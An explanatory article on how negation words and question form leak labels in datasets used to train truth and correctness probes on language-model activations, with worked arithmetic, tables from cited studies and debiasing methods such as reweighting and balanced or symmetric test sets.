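# Lexical shortcuts in truth probes: how negation and question form leak labels, and how balanced training sets prevent it

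## What a truth probe is, and how wording can give away the label

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict whether the text the model has just processed is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model may output a falsehood even when its internal state distinguishes the false answer from the right one, and a working probe would detect that distinction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the method to using only a brain scan to infer whether a person believes a claim.

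A probe learns from examples labeled true or false. If the true examples differ in wording from the false ones, the probe can score well on the wording alone. Suppose most of the false statements in a dataset contain the word "not". A classifier that has learned to label any statement containing "not" as false will look like a truth detector as long as it is tested only on statements from that dataset. Such a rule is a lexical shortcut, and the statistical link between wording and label that makes it work is a leak.

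### How a probe is made

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

That is the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), who follow what has become the usual method. They run statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled true or false, through the model and keep the activation at the last token, here the full stop. They use the last token because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole statement.

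The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

p(true | x) = σ(w · x + c), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and c is a constant. The product w · x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses this formula. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation of the training set first and omit the constant. In both versions, w defines a truth direction in the space of activations, along which true and false statements separate. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

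There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights step by step until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The difference of class means needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, so w = μ_true − μ_false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) favor the difference of means in *The Geometry of Truth*. They argue that logistic regression seeks the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which can tilt w away from the truth direction when another feature lies at an angle to it. Logistic regression was nevertheless one of the two most accurate of four kinds of probe in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), while the difference of means did reasonably well and a small neural network did worse.

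Finally, researchers test the probe on statements it was not trained on, typically a random fifth of the dataset. They measure either accuracy or AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random true example a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means perfect separation in reverse, with every false example scored above every true one. Good probes come close to 1. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a single direction on Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish words, and applies it to 200 other statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00.

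A random held-out test catches a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on wording that leaks the label. If "not" marks the false statements in the 80% of the data used for training, it also marks them in the 20% held out for testing, so the shortcut works just as well there.

### Why using activations is no protection

Wording can affect a probe even though the probe never receives the text, because the activations hold the text as well as anything the model has computed about it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Exceptions have probability zero when the model starts from random weights, and ordinary training does not create them. In billions of comparisons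 on six models, they found no two texts with the same activation. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact input from one layer's activations at all positions, by trying out tokens at each position until the activation matches. Doing this efficiently from the last activation alone is an open problem, though that activation contains the information needed.

Even if an algorithm can recover a word from an activation in principle, a linear probe may not be able to, because it can only compute a weighted sum. Whether a linear probe can detect a negation word therefore has to be tested. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, did this with BERT, an earlier-generation language model. They used pairs of texts, and the linear probe had to predict from the activation whether one text in the pair, the hypothesis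 or claim, contained any of 27 negation words, such as "no", "never" and "nobody". Half of the examples did, so guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the text pairs | BERT as pretrained | BERT after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| FEVER (does the evidence support a claim?) | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| MNLI (as SNLI, from more varied sources) | 52.8% | 85.2% |

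The pretrained model's result on MNLI is barely better than chance, so a linear probe is not guaranteed to find negation. But the probe found it easily after the model was trained on tasks in which negation words correlate with certain answers.

In newer models, plots of activations can show traces of wording. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-7B's activations for statements comparing two numbers, the points clustered by surface features such as the presence of the token "eighty". When they used the activation over a statement's last word instead of its full stop, they sometimes got a cluster of both true and false statements ending in "China". Poulis and colleagues suspect that probes on early layers capture surface features more than truth.

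### Polarity, match and the form of a question

A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. A statement has a match if it would be true with any negation removed, so an affirmative statement has a match when it is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have a match, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" do not.

| Statement | Polarity | Match | Truth label |
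|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | affirmative | yes | true |
| Paris is in Spain. | affirmative | no | false |
| Paris is not in France. | negated | yes | false |
| Paris is not in Spain. | negated | no | true |

If affirmative, match and true are each coded as +1 and their opposites as −1, truth is the product of polarity and match. In a dataset of only affirmative statements, truth always equals match, so a probe's score on that dataset can't show which of the two it has learned. In a dataset of only the first and third rows, truth always equals polarity, so the presence or absence of "not" determines the label. With all four rows in equal numbers, neither polarity nor match predicts truth on its own. A weighted sum of the two can't separate true from false statements either, because the true statements are at opposite corners of a square.

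The distinction may correspond to something inside the models. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies models that judge one sentence against another. It finds that one part of the activation represents whether the two sentences describe the same event, and a separate part represents whether their polarities agree. Changing both parts together steered the answer more reliably than changing either alone. The paper tested simple English sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, and the result may not carry over to sentences like "No one visited Paris".

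Many datasets consist of questions and answers instead of statements. A polar question asks for yes or no, such as "Is Paris in France?" An open question asks for content, such as "Which country is Paris in?" The label may record whether an answer supplied with the dataset is true (a truth label) or whether the model's own answer was right (a correctness label). Question form can leak a correctness label even if the dataset's makers did nothing to link the two. A blind guess at a polar question is right about half the time if yes and no are equally common, while a blind guess at a country is nearly always wrong. On facts the model does not know, the question's opening word therefore helps predict the label.

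### What a one-word rule scores

How much a leak is worth follows from two numbers. Take a dataset with as many true items as false ones, and let a be the share of the true items that contain "not" and b the share of the false items that do. The rule "contains *not*, so true" is right about a share a of the true items and a share 1 − b of the false ones. Each class makes up half of the data, so the accuracy is

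a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

If b is larger than a, the opposite rule does better and scores 1/2 + (b − a)/2. Training will settle on whichever rule pays, so the shortcut earns

1/2 + |a − b|/2.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the rule's accuracy is 65%. In a set of 100 true and 100 false items, it correctly labels the 50 true items with "not" and the 80 false items without it, or 130 out of 200. Its AUROC, with ties counting as half, is also 0.65.

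The rule's accuracy depends only on the gap between the shares of true and false items that contain the word. If nine in ten items of each class contain "not", the rule does no better than guessing. If every false item contains it and no true item does, the rule is perfect. Because the rule relies on which class contains the word more often, its accuracy falls from 65% to 35%, worse than guessing, on a dataset with the shares swapped.

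The gap also enters the probe itself, and for the difference of class means one can see exactly where. Suppose that "not" shifts an activation by the same vector v wherever it occurs, and that truth shifts it by a vector t. The average over the true items then contains t + a·v and the average over the false items contains b·v, so that

w = t + (a − b)·v.

Real activations are messier than the formula, but it shows how wording can outweigh truth in a probe. If v is ten times as long as t, a gap of 0.3 makes the wording part of the probe three times as long as the truth part. When the shares are equal, the wording part vanishes, which is the reason for balancing a training set.

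A rule based on a single word gives only a lower bound on how well wording can predict the label. For the best rule that uses several features at once, we compute the absolute difference between each feature pattern's share among the true items and its share among the false ones. Half the sum of these differences over all patterns replaces |a − b|. In the four Paris statements, neither "not" nor "France" predicts the label alone, but together they determine it.

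None of this shows whether a given probe uses the shortcut. If a probe has 80% accuracy on the dataset above, much of that accuracy might come from detecting the word "not", or none of it might.

### Three claims behind one score

People take a high probe score as evidence for three different claims: the wording predicts the label, the activations contain the truth value, and the model uses the truth value when producing its output.

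Whether the wording predicts the label depends only on the dataset, so it can be tested without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the letters and words of Marks and Tegmark's statements. On most of the sets they did little better than guessing, scoring 46% on the statements about cities, for example. But they scored 99% and 97% on the two sets that compare numbers, where wording is a strong clue: a statement of the form "x is larger than y" is usually true if it begins with "ninety". A probe that scores 98% on those two sets may be detecting truth, but the score isn't evidence that it is, because a classifier can do about as well from the wording alone.

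The claim that the activations contain the truth value has to mean that a simple probe can extract it from them where a similar classifier fails on the words alone. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot carry more information about the label than the text does, a point Garg takes from earlier work on probing. But they can make that information easier to extract. A classifier trained on the words of a few hundred statements has no basis for labeling "Paris is in France" as true, whereas the language model learned the fact in training, and its activations may mark the statement as true.

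Even then, the probe may extract something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can only train on settled facts, and that on settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. The probe could also be extracting how probable the text is. For affirmative statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France.

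A probe's score cannot establish that the model uses the truth value, because that is a claim about cause and effect. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, attributes this limitation to training the probe separately, on activations from a finished model, without regard to how the model uses them. The survey describes experiments with mixed results. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations and found that removing a property that a probe could read well did not always harm the model's predictions much. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted activations in the direction that a probe indicated, and the model did better on sentences that tested subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it did use the information.

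The evidence for truth comes from the same kind of intervention. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then swapped in single activations from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago. Swaps at the end of the statement moved the answer towards "TRUE". A swap replaces everything the activation holds, including information about the words, so it shows that the position matters but not what is stored there. Shifting activations only along the probe's direction is a more specific test, and it also made the model treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

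Both experiments measure a verdict that the prompt asked for. Herrmann and Levinstein note that it is much harder to say what using the truth would look like in free text, because a deceptive model would need the truth as much as an honest one.

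## How negation words come to predict the label

Negation words come to predict a label because of how people write or generate the examples. If dataset makers ask for false sentences, the quickest way to write one is to add "not" to a true sentence, so "not" becomes a sign of falsehood. If they collect corrections of popular misconceptions, "not" becomes a sign of truth, because such corrections are usually denials and usually true. Templates can produce either link, depending on which sentences get the "not" and what fills the blanks.

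Most of the evidence comes from language-understanding datasets that researchers examined between 2018 and 2020. The models from those years are obsolete, but the leaks are in the datasets, so better models do not remove them.

### Writers asked for a contradiction

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Stanford researchers built SNLI, a set of about 570,000 such pairs, by showing photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

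A classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, even though the label describes how the premise and hypothesis relate. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses, without the premises. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On SNLI's successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

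"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" was too, because it contradicts almost any activity in a photo, as was "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. But even the most predictive words occurred in only a small share of the hypotheses, so the classifier must have used many clues. Dropping the contradictions that contain "no" would not help because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, "no" would then appear mostly in the other two classes and become a clue for those.

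Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. In their SNLI counts, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 84% of the 31 occurrences of "no".

The classifier's lead was about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. On five other datasets, where people only judged existing pairs, the lead was zero on three and about 5 to 7 points on two. This fits the idea that having people write the hypotheses causes the leak, although the datasets also differ in size and number of labels.

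One set with machine-generated hypotheses is an exception. The classifier led by 21 points on it, partly because it could separate likely statements, such as "Experts were sentient", from unlikely ones, such as "The campaign was sentient". A truth probe is supposed to find this kind of knowledge about the world, so a high score from the text alone does not always indicate a leak.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple model of how a writer's habits skew a dataset. Applied to true and false statements, it starts from a world in which half of all statements with "not" are true. A writer thinks of a statement at random, but if it contains "not" and is true, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. All the false statements with "not" survive, and a share 1 − r of the true ones, so that

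p(false | "not") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

If a writer discards half of the true negated statements, 67% of the remaining negated statements are false. If the writer discards 80% of them, 83% are false. These percentages don't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data from the same writers does not reduce the leak.

### FEVER and its symmetric test set

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking dataset, is closer to what truth probes need. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering them. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from it. Negation was one of six permitted alterations. In trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim without adding "not", so the team supplied more examples and made the interface highlight altered claims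 containing the word.

This did not prevent the leak. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims without the evidence, and it scored 61.7% on three equally common labels. NSMN, a leading system that did read the evidence, scored 69.7%. The phrases most closely tied to refuted claims were nearly all negative:

| Phrase in the claim | Share refuted, training data | Share refuted, development data |
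|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |
| *all claims* | 20% | 33% |

Only one of these five phrases contains "not". The highlighting may have pushed annotators toward the other four, and anyone who checks a dataset by counting "not" would miss them.

BERT's score could also have come from knowledge, since BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from a large body of outside text and 54.1% with random vectors, which hold no outside knowledge. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore came from patterns in FEVER's claims.

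They then built a test set on which the claim alone is useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that states a contrary fact but has the same label. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is English | Evidence: Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supported | refuted |
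| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refuted | supported |

Every claim occurs once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. Any word or phrase in either therefore appears with "supported" exactly half the time, whether or not anyone has identified it as a clue. The team expanded 239 original pairs into 956 this way. Two people labeled 285 of the 956 afresh and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

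Writing a whole training set like this would have cost too much, so Schuster and colleagues reweighted the existing one. Each training example i gets a weight 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. For a phrase j and a label c, the bias is the label's share of the total weight of the claims containing the phrase:

b(j, c) = (weight of claims with phrase j and label c) / (weight of all claims with phrase j).

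An optimizer picks the α values that minimize the sum of every phrase's largest bias, plus a penalty that keeps the α values small. Training then multiplies each example's error by its weight, so a supported claim that contains "did not" counts for more. After reweighting, refuted claims made up 35% of the total weight of claims containing "did not", down from 83% and close to an even share of one third.

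| System | Ordinary test | New pairs | Ordinary test, reweighted | New pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

Both tests in the table use only the labels "supported" and "refuted", but a system that ignores the evidence can score below 50% on the new pairs. The scores for these pairs leave out the original pair from each group of four. If the system classified the original correctly, it gets only one of the remaining three right, or 33%. The systems tested therefore made some use of the evidence, though far less than their ordinary scores suggest.

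The drop may also overstate how much the models rely on giveaway phrases. The team chose originals that NSMN had classified correctly, which favors claims on which its shortcuts worked. Handwritten test sentences can also be hard for other reasons. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested one model for a different shortcut, treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another. On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the model scored 56.2% on a purpose-built test set but 93.6% on examples from the original data.

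Reweighting raised scores by about 3 points on the new pairs but lowered them by 2 to 5 points on the ordinary test. It balances one phrase at a time, so combinations of phrases can still predict the label. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) achieved a larger gain by training a second model on the claim alone, then using it so that the main model learns more from the examples the second model gets wrong. This raised BERT's score on the symmetric test by 9.8 points, to 66.25%, the best result in a comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020).

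### Questions without an answer

SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with Wikipedia paragraphs, and about a third of its training questions have no answer in the paragraph. Paid workers wrote these unanswerable questions on purpose, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) found that the share was much higher among training questions with negation words: 85% of those containing "n't" were unanswerable, and 89% of those containing "never". In four other question-answering datasets, where most of the unanswerable questions were unintentional, the figures ranged from 6% to 48%.

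Sen and Saffari also showed that such a leak can look like understanding. They trained a copy of BERT on each of the five datasets and then negated every test question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A model that understands the change should stop giving the original answer. The SQuAD model's score for matching the original answers fell from 75.6 to 2.0, while the other four models kept between 48% and 94% of their scores.

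This test can't distinguish a model that understands negation from one that treats any question with "n't" as unanswerable. The SQuAD model is the only one that appears to understand negation here, but it may have learned this shortcut, which often gives the right label in its training data. Testing it on negated questions that the paragraph does answer would show the difference. The label here is answerability, but negation can also predict a truth label if people are asked to write examples specifically for one class.

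### Corrections, templates and random fillers

Negation can predict the label because of a dataset's subject matter, as in TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions. The false answer to a question about knuckle cracking is that it causes arthritis, and the natural true answer is that it does not. Across many such questions, "not" comes to predict that an answer is true.

When sentences are built from templates, whether "not" leaks the label depends on how the sentences are generated. If a program starts from true affirmative sentences and makes the false ones by inserting "not", a rule that checks only for "not" scores 100%. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, avoided this in an artificial language of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". They began with equal numbers of affirmative and negated true sentences,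 and made the false ones by inserting "not" in the affirmative sentences and deleting it from the negated ones. "Not" was then equally common in both classes. BERT still learned to classify unseen sentences with 100% accuracy, so it must have learned which properties went with which subjects.

Filling templates at random leaks the label in a less obvious way. If a program completes "Paris is in ..." and "Paris is not in ..." with one of 50 countries at random, the first is true one time in 50 and the second 49 times in 50. In a set with equal numbers of each, the rule "true if it contains *not*, otherwise false" is right 98% of the time, even though the program treated both templates alike.

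When a language model fills in the blank, negation can come to predict "false" instead of "true". Kassner and Schütze found that BERT's first choice to complete "Birds cannot ..." was "fly", as it was for "Birds can ...". For one group of facts, the larger version of BERT made the same first choice with and without the negation 54% of the time. Whenever that shared choice correctly completes the affirmative sentence, the negated sentence is false. LLaMA-2-70B showed the same tendency on Marks and Tegmark's negated statements about cities.

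### Why the link misleads a probe too

These studies trained whole models, often on more than 100,000 examples, and training could change how the models represented negation. A probe is a small classifier that can't change the activations it receives, and it typically learns from a few hundred or a few thousand of them. It might therefore have less opportunity to pick up a shortcut.

The small number of examples makes the problem worse. A linear probe can almost always perfectly separate a few hundred activations of 4,096 numbers each, whatever their labels. Many weight vectors then fit the training data equally well, including some that rely on truth and some that rely on "not", so the training method determines which one the probe learns.

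Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin classifier gives weight to numbers in the activation that carry a correlated property, even when other numbers depend only on the property of interest and predict its label perfectly. The correlation need only hold among the examples nearest the boundary. A maximum-margin classifier separates the classes by the widest possible gap, as logistic regression does if it runs long enough on separable data.

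Suppose a probe reads two numbers for each statement. The first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is −k if the statement contains "not" and +k if it does not. If all the false training statements contain "not" and none of the true ones do, the training points are (1, k) and (−1, −k). A probe that uses only the first number puts each point at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe with weights (1, k) increases that distance to √(1 + k²), so training favors the probe that uses both numbers.

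The second probe gives a true statement with "not", the point (1, −k), a score of 1 − k². If k = 1, the score is zero and the probe does not classify the statement either way. If k = 3, the score is −8, and the probe labels the true statement as false with high confidence. Subtracting one class mean from the other gives the same weights here, up to a constant factor.

Small datasets can also leak by accident. If 50 statements contain "not" and a coin toss decides whether each is true, the share of true ones has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A split of 57% to 43% is therefore unremarkable, and the probe will learn from it even if no writer was biased. Setting exact counts for each combination of negation and label, instead of sampling at random, prevents this.

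### Whether negation is legitimate evidence

Someone who knows nothing about medicine would usually be right to guess that a denial on a medical myth-busting website is true. If denials are true more often in such a collection, it may seem unreasonable to stop a probe from using that pattern.

Joshi and colleagues object to treating negation as noise for a different reason. They define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced with something else. This probability is often high for "not", but about zero for a director's name in a film review, since changing the name wouldn't change the reviewer's opinion. Even an ideal reader has to take negation into account, so a method that makes a classifier ignore it will make the classifier worse.

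Researchers trained small networks on number sequences whose label depended on whether the first two symbols matched, with the answer reversed if a certain symbol was present. A statement's truth depends in the same way on whether its content matches the facts and whether it is negated. The reversing symbol remained easy to read from the networks' internal representations even when it did not predict the label by itself, because the networks needed it. In a language model, accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers erased information about word overlap, which the model needed for its task, but only slightly when they erased information about an irrelevant punctuation mark.

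This is a good argument against deleting negation from the activations, but it does not justify letting negation leak the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that a word can be uninformative about the label by itself even though changing the word changes the label. In the four Paris statements, removing "not" from either negated statement reverses its truth, yet one of the two is true and the other is false. A probe can use negation properly, in combination with the match, even when negated statements are true as often as they are false.

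Whether to remove a word's correlation with the label depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain the word are positive, so a program that sorts reviews by sentiment should use it. But a test of whether a program understands reviews should not reward relying on the word, because it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

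A truth probe is a test, since its purpose is to find out what the model's internal state distinguishes. The rule that denials are true labels both "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" and "Smoking does not cause lung cancer" as true, although the second is false. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in 2019. The wording is the same before and after her win, so no rule based on wording could label the sentence correctly at both times. A probe that learned from corrections of myths that "not" means true would do worse than guessing on FEVER's negated claims.

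Someone who applies the probe to a known source can still benefit from that source's base rates by adjusting the probe's output afterwards. Suppose true and false statements are equally common in the source, and "not" occurs in 50% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The user can then multiply a balanced probe's odds of truth by 2.5 for each statement containing "not", and change the factor when the source changes.

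## How the form of a question comes to predict the label

In question datasets, the form of a question predicts the correctness label because a blind guess is right far more often on a polar (yes/no) question than on an open one. The answer "yes" also predicts the truth label "true" in many collections of polar questions, because the right answer is "yes" more often than "no".

### Lucky guesses

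Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts it is asked about and guesses at the rest, and that a guess is right with probability g. Its success rate is

k + (1 − k)·g.

A model that has learned 40% of the facts behind each type of question will then answer 70% of polar questions correctly (g = 0.5) but only 40% of open ones (g close to 0).

In *P ≈ NP, at least in Visual Question Answering*, Jolly, Palacio and colleagues (2020) studied a dataset of questions about photographs, where 38% of the questions are polar (yes/no). A random guess is right half the time on the polar questions and 0.03% of the time on the open ones, which have more than 3,000 possible answers. They trained a system that scored 80.4% on polar questions and 51.4% on open ones.

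For a simpler case, take 500 polar questions that a model answers with 70% success and 500 open ones that it answers with 30% success:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Polar | 350 | 150 |
| Open | 150 | 350 |

The rule that polar questions are answered correctly and open ones wrongly is right for 700 of the 1,000 questions, or 70%. Its AUROC is also 0.70. AUROC is the chance that the rule scores a random correctly answered question above a random wrongly answered one, with ties counting as half. In 49% of such pairs the correctly answered question is polar and the other is open, in 9% the reverse is true, and in 42% both have the same form and tie, which gives 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. Among polar questions alone, or open questions alone, the rule gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50.

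The same calculation shows how form inflates the score of a probe with some real skill. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.60 within each form and also scores every polar question above every open one. Its AUROC on the mixed set is then 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.74. Reports of a correctness probe on mixed questions should therefore give the AUROC for each form separately.

The leak may not show up in accuracy at all. At the success rates Jolly and colleagues found, the rule would be right about 61% of the time, slightly worse than calling every answer correct (62%). But its AUROC would be about 0.65, because ranking polar questions higher still tends to place correct answers above incorrect ones.

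Lucky guesses also make correctness a less accurate measure of what the model knows. When a model knows 40% of the facts, 30 of every 70 correct answers to polar questions are guesses. A probe that perfectly separated known facts from unknown ones would have an AUROC of 1 on open questions but only 0.79 on polar ones, because a lucky guess reflects no more knowledge than an unlucky one. Balancing the two forms removes the shortcut but doesn't raise this ceiling, which is a good reason to leave polar questions out of a correctness dataset.

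### How easily form can be read

A probe can only use the form of a question if the activations reveal it. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, tested this on 8,620 questions in seven languages, about half of them yes/no questions. They trained classifiers on TF-IDF features, which are counts of word pieces weighted toward rarer ones. They also trained small neural networks on the activations from each of the 12 layers of Glot500-m, a multilingual model.

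| Language | Better of two word-count classifiers | Best probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4% | 85.7% |
| Finnish | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| Russian | 86.4% | 97.3% |
| English | 83.6% | 97.3% |
| Korean | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Indonesian | 67.3% | 80.9% |
| Japanese | 64.1% | 82.6% |

Arabic marks polar questions with a separate word, so counting words is nearly enough to identify them. The cues in Japanese are much weaker. "Ashita kimasu ka?" asks whether someone is coming tomorrow and "Itsu kimasu ka?" asks when they are coming, but both use the same verb and final particle. In Japanese, a classifier using word counts did only moderately better than guessing, while the probe was right more than 80% of the time. So in some languages a text-only baseline could miss a form leak that a probe can exploit.

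Picking the best of 12 layers slightly inflates the probes' scores, and these probes were not linear. The word-count scores understate how much the text reveals, because counts ignore word order. In English, "is" occurs in both "Is Paris in France?" and "What is the capital of France?", but it comes first only in the polar question. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) identified likely polar questions in Google searches by checking whether the first word was one of 13, such as "did", "is" or "can". A test for a form leak should therefore include the first word as a separate feature.

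The baseline should also keep function words. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares a TF-IDF baseline with probes that predict a model's success, but removes common words before counting. Standard lists of such words include "is", "does", "who" and "which", so this kind of baseline can pick up a question's topic but loses most of the evidence of its form.

### Subtracting what the question predicts

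In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to determine how much of a real probe's score comes from the question and how much from the model's knowledge. They had LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answer factual questions from memory and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a three-layer network to predict the mark from the model's activation at the point where the answer begins.

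For comparison, Seo and colleagues trained a similar network on question vectors from sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, less than 0.3% of LLaMA's size. This network has no access to LLaMA and predicts from each question's vector whether LLaMA will succeed. They subtracted its score from the probe's and treated the remainder as the contribution of LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge.

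sBERT did well. On six datasets its AUROC, multiplied by 100, ranged from 66.67 to 82.61. Some of this came from topic. On ParaRel, where success varied widely between subject areas, the score fell from 82.61 to 57.55 when the test questions came from areas absent from the training data.

Seo and colleagues measured the effect of form by removing the "comparison" questions from HotpotQA, which ask for yes or no or for a choice between two named options. The probe's AUROC fell from 80.58 to 73.17. They also removed questions with yes/no or numerical answers from Mintaka, another question set, and repeated both tests on the 70B version of LLaMA.

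| Questions | Model | Probe | sBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all | 8B | 80.58 | 70.14 | 10.44 |
| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 8B | 73.17 | 55.37 | 17.80 |
| HotpotQA, all | 70B | 74.41 | 63.78 | 10.63 |
| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 70B | 69.42 | 54.56 | 14.86 |
| Mintaka, all | 8B | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical | 8B | 75.70 | 64.06 | 11.64 |
| Mintaka, all | 70B | 76.43 | 65.75 | 10.68 |
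| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical | 70B | 75.54 | 64.35 | 11.19 |

Some of these differences differ from those printed in the paper, which contains several errors. Its comparison of HotpotQA before and after the removal lists sBERT's original AUROC as 68.37. That number and the accuracy beside it match the HaluEval column of an earlier table, which gives 70.14 for HotpotQA. With 70.14, the 8B probe's original lead is 10.44 points, not 12.21. Some of the printed differences for Mintaka also don't match the scores they are supposed to come from.

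The paper's success rates by question type are also unreliable. It lists 85% for comparison questions and 68% for HotpotQA's other questions, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 33%. LLaMA probably still did better on comparison questions, because the overall rate drops to 29% without them.

On HotpotQA, sBERT seems to have relied mostly on question form, since its score fell close to chance once the comparison questions were removed. The probe's score fell by about 7 points. On Mintaka, the same kind of removal lowered the probe's score by less than 1.5 points, so the size of the leak depends heavily on the dataset.

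The subtraction depends on three assumptions. The first is that a probe's AUROC is the sum of a part due to the question and a part due to the model. The second is that sBERT captures the same information about the question as LLaMA's activations do, because the subtraction counts anything it misses as self-awareness. The third is that the knowledge encoded in sBERT is unrelated to the knowledge encoded in LLaMA, which is doubtful because famous people and places appear often in almost any training text. If sBERT's vectors reflect how well known a person is, the subtraction also removes part of the signal that comes from LLaMA's knowledge of that person.

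Adding up is the weakest of the three. In the example with 1,000 questions, form alone had an AUROC of 0.70 and the probe 0.74, a difference of 0.04. Within either form, form alone scored 0.50 and the same probe 0.60, a difference of 0.10. The difference more than doubled because form could no longer contribute to either score. Seo and colleagues interpret the larger differences after removal to mean that the probe makes more use of the model's knowledge when shortcuts are scarce, but the arithmetic alone could produce them.

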